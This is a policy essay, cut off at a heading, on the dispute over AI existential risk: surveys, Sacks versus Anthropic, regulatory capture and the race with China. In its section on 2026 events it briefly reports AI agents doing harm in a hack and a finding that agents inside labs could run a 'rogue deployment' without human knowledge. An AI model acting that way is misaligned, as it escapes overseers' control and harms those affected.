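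Safety researchers made up only 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten respondents. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Experts who already cared about AI safety may also have been more willing to reply.

Field suspects that sceptics simply don't know the safety literature. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, and those who knew more were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also randomly assigned each respondent a short passage to read. Most got a warning about AI or other technologies, and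 the rest got an ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect. One passage is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that information alone would end the disagreement.

The survey also can't show that beliefs about AI drive party allegiance, because it didn't ask about politics. Industry respondents leaned slightly towards the tool view, while most technology workers who donate to candidates give to Democrats. If the respondents are at all like those donors, thinking of AI as a tool doesn't make someone a Trump supporter.

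In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

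Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers surveyed put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, even though occupations are made up largely of tasks. Answers also implied much later dates for machines that could do every task when the survey named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents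 are experts in AI, not forecasting. A probability of 5 per cent from such a survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it is a poor estimate of the danger itself.

Other critics object to asking researchers for a probability at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides researchers' uncertainty and treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers to name, in their own words, their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Their analysis covers 4,260 responses from almost 100,000 invitations.

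The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher may give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Another 4 per cent of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named alignment and control, which many people in the AI safety camp would count as the same fear as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits. Those scientists don't clearly belong with either the doomers or the accelerationists.

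Researchers seem to have become more worried since 2023. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reported that Grace's next survey, in 2024, reached 1,580 researchers. Over half put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

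Many AI researchers expect AI to change gradually from a tool into an agent. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most described a progression from assistants that speed up a programmer, to systems that handle parts of a project alone, to systems that run whole research projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more likely than frontier lab staff to doubt that it would lead to explosive growth. Lab staff know more about the latest systems, but they also have more reason to believe those systems are important. Ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, so these numbers can't be generalized to the whole field.

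### Sacks's argument against the "doomers"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment. Within days David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post with Tyler Cowen's endorsement, and *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) divides his argument into four reasons.

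Sacks's main reason was competition. He wrote that five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another, whereas the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Sacks thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and he expected rivalry between companies to prevent it.

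This was fair evidence that no runaway lead had begun. But the theory predicts such a lead only once AI can do most of the work of AI research, which no system could do in August 2025. Many people who fear AI never expected a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has long argued that take-off will be more gradual, yet Alexander quotes him giving a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Competition protects people from a monopolist, but it doesn't help if none of the competitors can control their systems, and it gives each of them a reason to hurry.

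Sacks also pointed to open-source models, which he said offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. If so, no company can easily keep AI to itself. That worries people who think the models may become dangerous, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

Sacks's third reason was that general models would share the market with specialised products, many of them from start-ups. This is good news for investors in start-ups, but it has little bearing on whether anyone will lose control of AI.

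Sacks's fourth reason was central to the dispute. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". People had to give them goals and context, check the output and repeat, so he considered predictions of mass unemployment as overhyped as AGI. Lichtenberg replied with a survey that found a 140 per cent jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half the cuts connected to AI and "technological updates", but a single month of data can't settle whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

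A machine can be dangerous without choosing its own objective, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. To rebut this, Sacks would have had to show that AI systems given a human objective would pursue it only by acceptable means. Checking their output can show this only while people can understand that output.

Sacks hedged, writing that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan was less careful and called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, answered that OpenAI had overhyped GPT-5 but that the model roughly fit the existing trend. He added that the world would change radically if that trend continued. Miles had the stronger argument, since one disappointing release can't disprove a forecast about the next several years.

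### AI as a normal or social technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both sides have misunderstood what AI is. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare it to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because many organisations must adapt to a laboratory breakthrough before it can transform society. They also expect people and institutions to keep control of AI through ordinary means such as audits, regulation and limits on what a system may do.

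*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to markets, bureaucracies and print. A price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy. A large model similarly summarises and recombines an enormous body of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants. People mistake the model for an agent because it talks, just as they speak of what "the market" wants. Land and Verdon take such talk about markets literally, and Farrell and colleagues think treating language models as minds is the same mistake.

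Farrell and colleagues' approach draws attention to who owns the models, whether the people who supply the writing get paid, and whether culture becomes more uniform. It answers the fear of losing control less well. Markets and bureaucracies aren't conscious agents, yet they produce results that nobody in them intended, and a model run in a loop can take actions whether or not it is called an agent. Farrell and colleagues concede that artificial systems could in principle become agents, but in March 2025 they insisted that large models were no more agents than library catalogues, and that adding data and computing power wouldn't change this.

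Many researchers agreed with them about the limits of scale. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Labs have since relied heavily on other methods too, such as training models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, so later progress doesn't clearly show whether that opinion was right.

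### What happened by December 2026

Sacks was right that competition would last. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Open-weight models also remain competitive, though the best are Chinese. No lab has left the others behind, and the version of the Singularity in which AI transforms the world within hours hasn't occurred.

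Public releases may make the race look closer than it is. The Jerusalem Post also reported that OpenAI had held back a more powerful model. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most useful for research to themselves. If they do, one company could pull ahead while the products on sale still looked alike, and outsiders could learn late of the wide gap in ability that Verdon fears.

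Sacks and Krishnan were wrong to treat a disappointing summer as a sign of the technology's direction. ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the aim. People could solve every environment, but the best models at first scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version and 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. These results show that models now need far less of the step-by-step guidance that Sacks described, though they don't show that models choose their own ultimate goals, because the test's designers still decide what counts as winning.

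AI has also begun to speed up AI research, as rationalists have predicted since the 1990s. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in May that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusions about this risk, partly because of the size and framing of a survey it relied on. In November, with access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the gain to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

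Doubling the rate of progress is a large change, but the intelligence explosion argument that Grace put to researchers supposes that technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. The estimate also covers tasks with a clear measure of success. Much of the work in the economy is harder to specify, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that society will change slowly while the technology changes fast.

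The comparison with library catalogues now looks much less convincing. People had given OpenAI's agents their objective, as Sacks said they must, but the agents still did harm in the July hack of Hugging Face. By June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Farrell and colleagues' claim that models only recombine what people have written also looks much weaker. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

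These events support the rationalists' claim that capable systems may use dangerous means, but they don't confirm Yudkowsky's whole forecast. The break-in did limited harm, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that it led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development, which is how advocates of careful building hope safety will work. Yudkowsky would reply that a more capable system wouldn't reveal itself, and no event in 2026 tested that claim.

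The agent view has gained support outside the rationalist camp. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House before joining OpenAI, wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible", according to Axios. In September, Christiano told colleagues and the public that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

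### An illustration: when does a delay pay?

People with the same values can reach opposite policies because they disagree about these facts. Suppose that a delay in AI development would cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. Suppose also that it would cost 0.5 per cent of the future's value, because medicines and growth would arrive later. Both numbers are invented. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the future and p is its probability without a delay, the delay gains 0.1 × p and costs 0.005. It therefore pays only if

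0.1 × p > 0.005, or p > 5 per cent.

| p(doom) without a delay | Gain from delay | Cost of delay | Net result | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | −0.49% | Press on |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | Either |
| 20% | 2% | 0.5% | +1.5% | Delay |

These estimates cover much of the range of serious opinion. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool might say 0.1 per cent. The median in Grace's 2023 survey was 5 per cent, which is at the threshold. Yoshua Bengio gave 20 per cent in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

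An expert's answer can also depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if progress to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. If such a catastrophe counted as the loss of everything, the delay would be a mistake in the slow case and worthwhile in the rapid one. But humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, so the risk would have to be higher to justify the delay.

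Critics dispute every number in the calculation. The threshold equals the loss from the delay divided by the proportion of the risk the delay removes, so changing either figure moves it. If advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.5 per cent of the people now alive. A ten-year delay would raise that to 2.5 per cent and the threshold to 25 per cent. For a longtermist who expects civilisation to last a million years, two years is such a small loss that the threshold falls to about 0.002 per cent, and nearly any admitted risk justifies waiting.

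Others deny that anyone can give a meaningful value for p. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, and the published figures often describe different things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of the two would have no clear meaning. Even without a known value for p, the calculation can show what someone must believe to favour a policy.

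Verdon and Sacks would add a risk, missing from the table, that an authority strong enough to enforce a delay would abuse its power. If enforcement added a 0.5 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, the threshold would double to 10 per cent.

The Trump administration rejects the assumption that a delay would reduce the risk. According to Axios, the Treasury responded to calls for a pause by saying that "the Chinese won't pause". If an American delay let a less careful developer take the lead, it would not reduce the risk and might increase it. An official who believes this can accept a p(doom) of 20 per cent and still oppose the delay.

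## Are the warnings sincere or a bid for regulatory capture?

Sacks thinks some people calling for caution are dishonest as well as mistaken. He accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Established companies in many industries have done this, so the accusation is worth taking seriously.

### How safety rules could protect the largest labs

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for every company. Suppose tests, lawyers and auditors cost $10 million per model. That adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 50 per cent to the cost of a $20 million one. If a government must also approve each model before release, a large lab can rely on income from its existing products while it waits, but a start-up may run out of money.

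Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small developers. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for Andreessen Horowitz that these exemptions often fail. The cost of any one model is hard to determine because developers build on one another's models. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, made one of its models by retraining Meta's published Llama. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and the two companies' research behind it close to $1 billion. Limits based on a model's size go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI wanted to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Two years later, that rule would have covered almost every serious developer.

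Publishers of open-weight models have the most to fear from regulation. Nobody can take back a model once it is published, so a rule that made developers keep control of their models would in practice ban publishing them. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more consolidated.

### The attack on Anthropic and its allies

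In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" that people could tame only if they first admitted it was real. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes the essay and Sacks's response that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

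Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He thought simple national standards could protect smaller firms. Anthropic had recently supported SB 53, a California law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 is a poor example of capture because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had passed that threshold, and very few start-ups ever will. Sacks had a better case against state laws in general, because fifty different laws could burden a small company even if each was mild.

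The following month Sacks extended the charge to effective altruists. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict rules on AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and says these donors have together given more than $1 billion to work on existential risk from AI.

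Some of the money goes to journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center's fellowship programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, for journalism on abundance and economic growth. The Argument later published a piece headlined "We need to be able to sue AI companies", a remedy Sacks himself would recommend in 2026.

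The donors probably do influence specialists. A lawmaker who reads a think tank's report, takes advice from a policy fellow and sees a news story about AI risk may not realise that one foundation helped pay for all three. But this money is a weak explanation of public opinion. Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States, but the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, and China censors its press. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors had shaped public opinion, more people would presumably fear extinction.

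Some of these donors also had a financial interest in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested too. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. If regulation shut out Anthropic's rivals, some of the people who funded the arguments for regulation would profit. Their concern about AI predates the company, but outsiders have good reason to want these ties disclosed.

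### Sacks's challenge to slow down unasked

By August 2026 the argument had moved to who should control powerful AI. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company. This was hearsay, and Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks wrote that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute" and "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his warning that under a regulator, models would have to wait for approval like drivers at a licensing office.

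Kahn replied that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to follow many rules, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. He is right that regulation needn't end competition. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a rule that drove out two of them would hurt competition much more than one that closed two restaurants.

In September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Musk supported him. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks responded that the two companies were the frontier, so they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede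 product liability. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Product liability lets people sue a manufacturer whose defective product injures them. Under strict liability, they must prove the defect and the injury but not carelessness. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to approve its products first. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. Josh Marshall, who dislikes Sacks intensely, agreed in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* that liability is a key issue, because big technology companies have long left other people to bear the costs of their actions.

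Sacks's worry about approval also has a precedent. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device protects its maker from many lawsuits under state law. An AI lab with a government certificate might hope for similar protection. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that approval is no defence.

Liability is much less effective against a catastrophe. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a disaster that killed 100 million people would do over $1,000 trillion of damage. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Even if a court took the whole company, its owners would pay for less than a thousandth of the harm, so they have far too little financial reason to prevent it. If humanity went extinct, no court would be left to make them pay anything. American product liability is also mostly state law,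 so Sacks's remedy would work only if any federal override of state AI rules left product liability intact.

### Alexander's reply

The sincerity of a warning, its truth and the effect of a rule are separate matters. Amodei could sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone, be wrong, and support a rule that happens to protect Anthropic. A cynic could also give an accurate warning for profit. Scott Alexander's reply of October 2026 is mainly about sincerity.

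Alexander first cites worried experts who have no company to protect. Most of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey were academics, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Others risked losing money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. These cases refute the idea that companies invented the fear, but they don't show why a company supports a particular bill.

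His next argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion about AI strategy, in which Amodei, who didn't yet work in technology, debated Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of labs. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

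This is Alexander's best evidence, because nobody in 2013 could have been protecting a company that began in 2021. Altman also called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. His later record is less reassuring, because by 2023 he was saying he didn't expect extinction. He may have honestly changed his mind, or the warning may no longer have been useful to OpenAI. Amodei's early belief in the danger also doesn't explain everything he does now, since Anthropic's business depends on the further belief that careful people should build the dangerous technology themselves. Someone can hold that belief sincerely and still find it easier to hold because they profit from it.

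The weakest of Alexander's three arguments is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Baker's complaints support it, since he blames Amodei's warnings for public hostility that has helped opponents of data centres. Making business harder for the whole industry would be an odd way to make money. But the warnings haven't visibly hurt Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose more than sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026. They may even attract customers, who may assume that an AI capable of causing a catastrophe can also do ordinary office work.

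Reed Albergotti, a journalist with long experience of corporate spin, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei were sincere in their warnings. He also thought the accusation of regulatory capture was convenient for those who made it.

### Why a worried lab might keep building

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. A hypothetical case with two equally advanced labs shows how this answers Sacks. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If one slows down, the chance falls to 8 per cent, but that lab loses its customers to the other. If both slow down, it falls to 3 per cent and neither loses customers to the other. Each lab may want the joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from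 agreeing to limit output, so the companies want legal protection before they make a deal.

On these invented figures, a lab that slowed down alone would cut the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, saving an expected 160 million of the eight billion people alive. Someone who cared mainly about those lives would slow down and accept the loss of business. To justify continuing, a lab must also believe that its presence at the frontier makes everyone safer, for example because it would spend its lead on safety research and a less careful rival wouldn't.

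That belief now divides the AI safety camp. In autumn 2026 Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), in which worried employees quit the labs and warn the public. He supports a global pause, but if that fails he wants careful labs to be able to get ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as racing, since every racer thinks the good side should win. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. The labs have a reason, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is good enough.

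The legal obstacle may also be smaller than the companies suggest. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives the companies several ways to work together on safety. They still asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are no allies of Trump's, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another structure for safety talks. A narrow exemption for specified safety measures, with a regulator present, would solve much of the coordination problem. By asking for a broad one, the companies gave their critics a fair reason to be suspicious.

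### What the accusers stand to gain

Some opponents of AI regulation and sceptics of the warnings also have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California AI bill in a letter that mentioned its AI investments and its more than $35 billion in committed capital. Rules that delay or restrict AI companies' products would reduce the value of the firm's shares in those companies. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train models, so a slowdown would threaten its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023 and said he had never worried about it. Yann LeCun, the most eminent scientific sceptic, runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander notes.

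Sacks has financial interests of his own. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He rejected the article's suggestion that he was using his office to benefit himself, and according to White House ethics waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets. He was also hostile to regulation decades before he made these investments, which should count in his favour if Amodei's record from 2013 counts in Amodei's.

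### Telling concern from self-interest

Warnings alone don't establish a lab's motive, because a sincere lab and a cynical one could both issue them. A lab's position on exemptions for small firms is better evidence, since a company that wanted to crush start-ups would oppose them. Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and SB 53 fits that description. But such exemptions don't protect frontier rivals, and Anthropic could still gain from rules that a rival with fewer safety staff found hard to meet.

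Supporting a rule that burdens oneself is also good evidence of sincerity, if the burden is real. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken alongside the laws it wants. Dave Karpf, the political scientist who attacked the Little Tech Agenda, doubts that voluntary steps are worth much. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish banks, while the outside evaluators Amodei welcomes can't punish Anthropic. He adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow everyone down. A slowdown that kept the labs in their current positions would benefit the leader, so support for limits that bound the most advanced lab first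 and let others catch up would be stronger evidence.

A sincere campaign could also produce a captured regulator. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that advocates of regulation hadn't thought much about how capture might make catastrophe more likely. An agency that relied on the labs for staff and test results, for instance, might certify dangerous models as safe.

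The accusers' proposals deserve the same scrutiny. Appenzeller and Perault want thresholds based on revenue, as in SB 53, but they rejected a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold and viewed a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold more favorably. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, so the Texas threshold would have exempted the company that Sacks accuses of regulatory capture. A threshold of a few billion dollars would cover the leading labs and exempt nearly every start-up. Each side's willingness to accept such a threshold would be better evidence of its motives than its claims about the other side.

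## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Even if the warnings are honest and the law is well drafted, the law would restrain only American companies. The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that Chinese companies would carry on and overtake American ones. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump answered that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

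### The race argument

The administration and its allies on the Tech Right expect AI to decide which country is stronger. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them lets its owner break into an enemy's networks. An economy with cheap machine labour can afford more of everything, including weapons. If they are right and China keeps building, an American pause changes only who gets the technology first. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Forlini mentions a less strategic worry in the administration, that a slowdown would sink a stock market held up by AI shares.

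This is a strong case against a long pause by America alone, but a country several months ahead could require a few weeks of testing for each new model and still keep its lead.

The word "wins" also implies a finish line. Rationalists think self-improving AI might create one by putting its owner permanently ahead. If Sacks was right to dismiss that idea, being three months behind in AI is a bit like being three months behind in any other important industry, which is unpleasant but recoverable. It is hard for an official to believe both that superintelligence is a fantasy and that a short delay would lose everything.

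### How large the lead is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available proprietary model had reached each open-weight model's score on an index from the tester Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

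Such figures depend on the date chosen. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day.

Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. An index from the research group Epoch AI shows an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of task a model can complete, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident.

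All these measures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with America. Chinese companies may have better models that they don't publish, which would make the American lead smaller than it appears, but American labs also have unreleased models, which would make it larger.

China's progress may also depend partly on America's. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many companies use distillation. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, slower progress at American labs would slow China as well, though a Chinese lab could still overtake an American one that made no progress for years.

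### What a lead is for

The AI safety camp's oldest answer is that racing makes the technology more dangerous for everyone. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. The winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. When teams are close, a small cut in safety can decide who wins, so each has a reason to make it. Greater hostility between teams can also raise the danger, because a team that dreads its rival's victory will accept more risk to prevent it. The model assumes the first powerful AI will be decisive, so its conclusions are weaker if Sacks is right about gradual progress.

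A country with a comfortable lead can be more careful, which is the main link between Amodei's fear of AI and his fear of China. His September essay says a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", but also that a worldwide slowdown requires China's cooperation. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. By Raschka's figures, though, the lead would allow about three months of extra safety work. That is enough to test a model thoroughly, but few people who think alignment is unsolved expect to solve it in that time.

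Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster no matter who builds a superintelligence, so they can value a lead only as something to bargain with. The disagreement is mostly about how much a careful developer could reduce the risk. Someone who thinks careful developers would cut it to 5 per cent has good reason to want them to lead, but if the risk would still be 95 per cent, it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence first.

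Critics also accuse Amodei of bringing on the race he fears. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults him for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country arms itself because another's defensive measures look like aggression. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes a similar complaint about his June 2026 essay on AI policy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while America was restricting China's access to computing power. One possible answer is for America to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep them.

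### Whether China would agree

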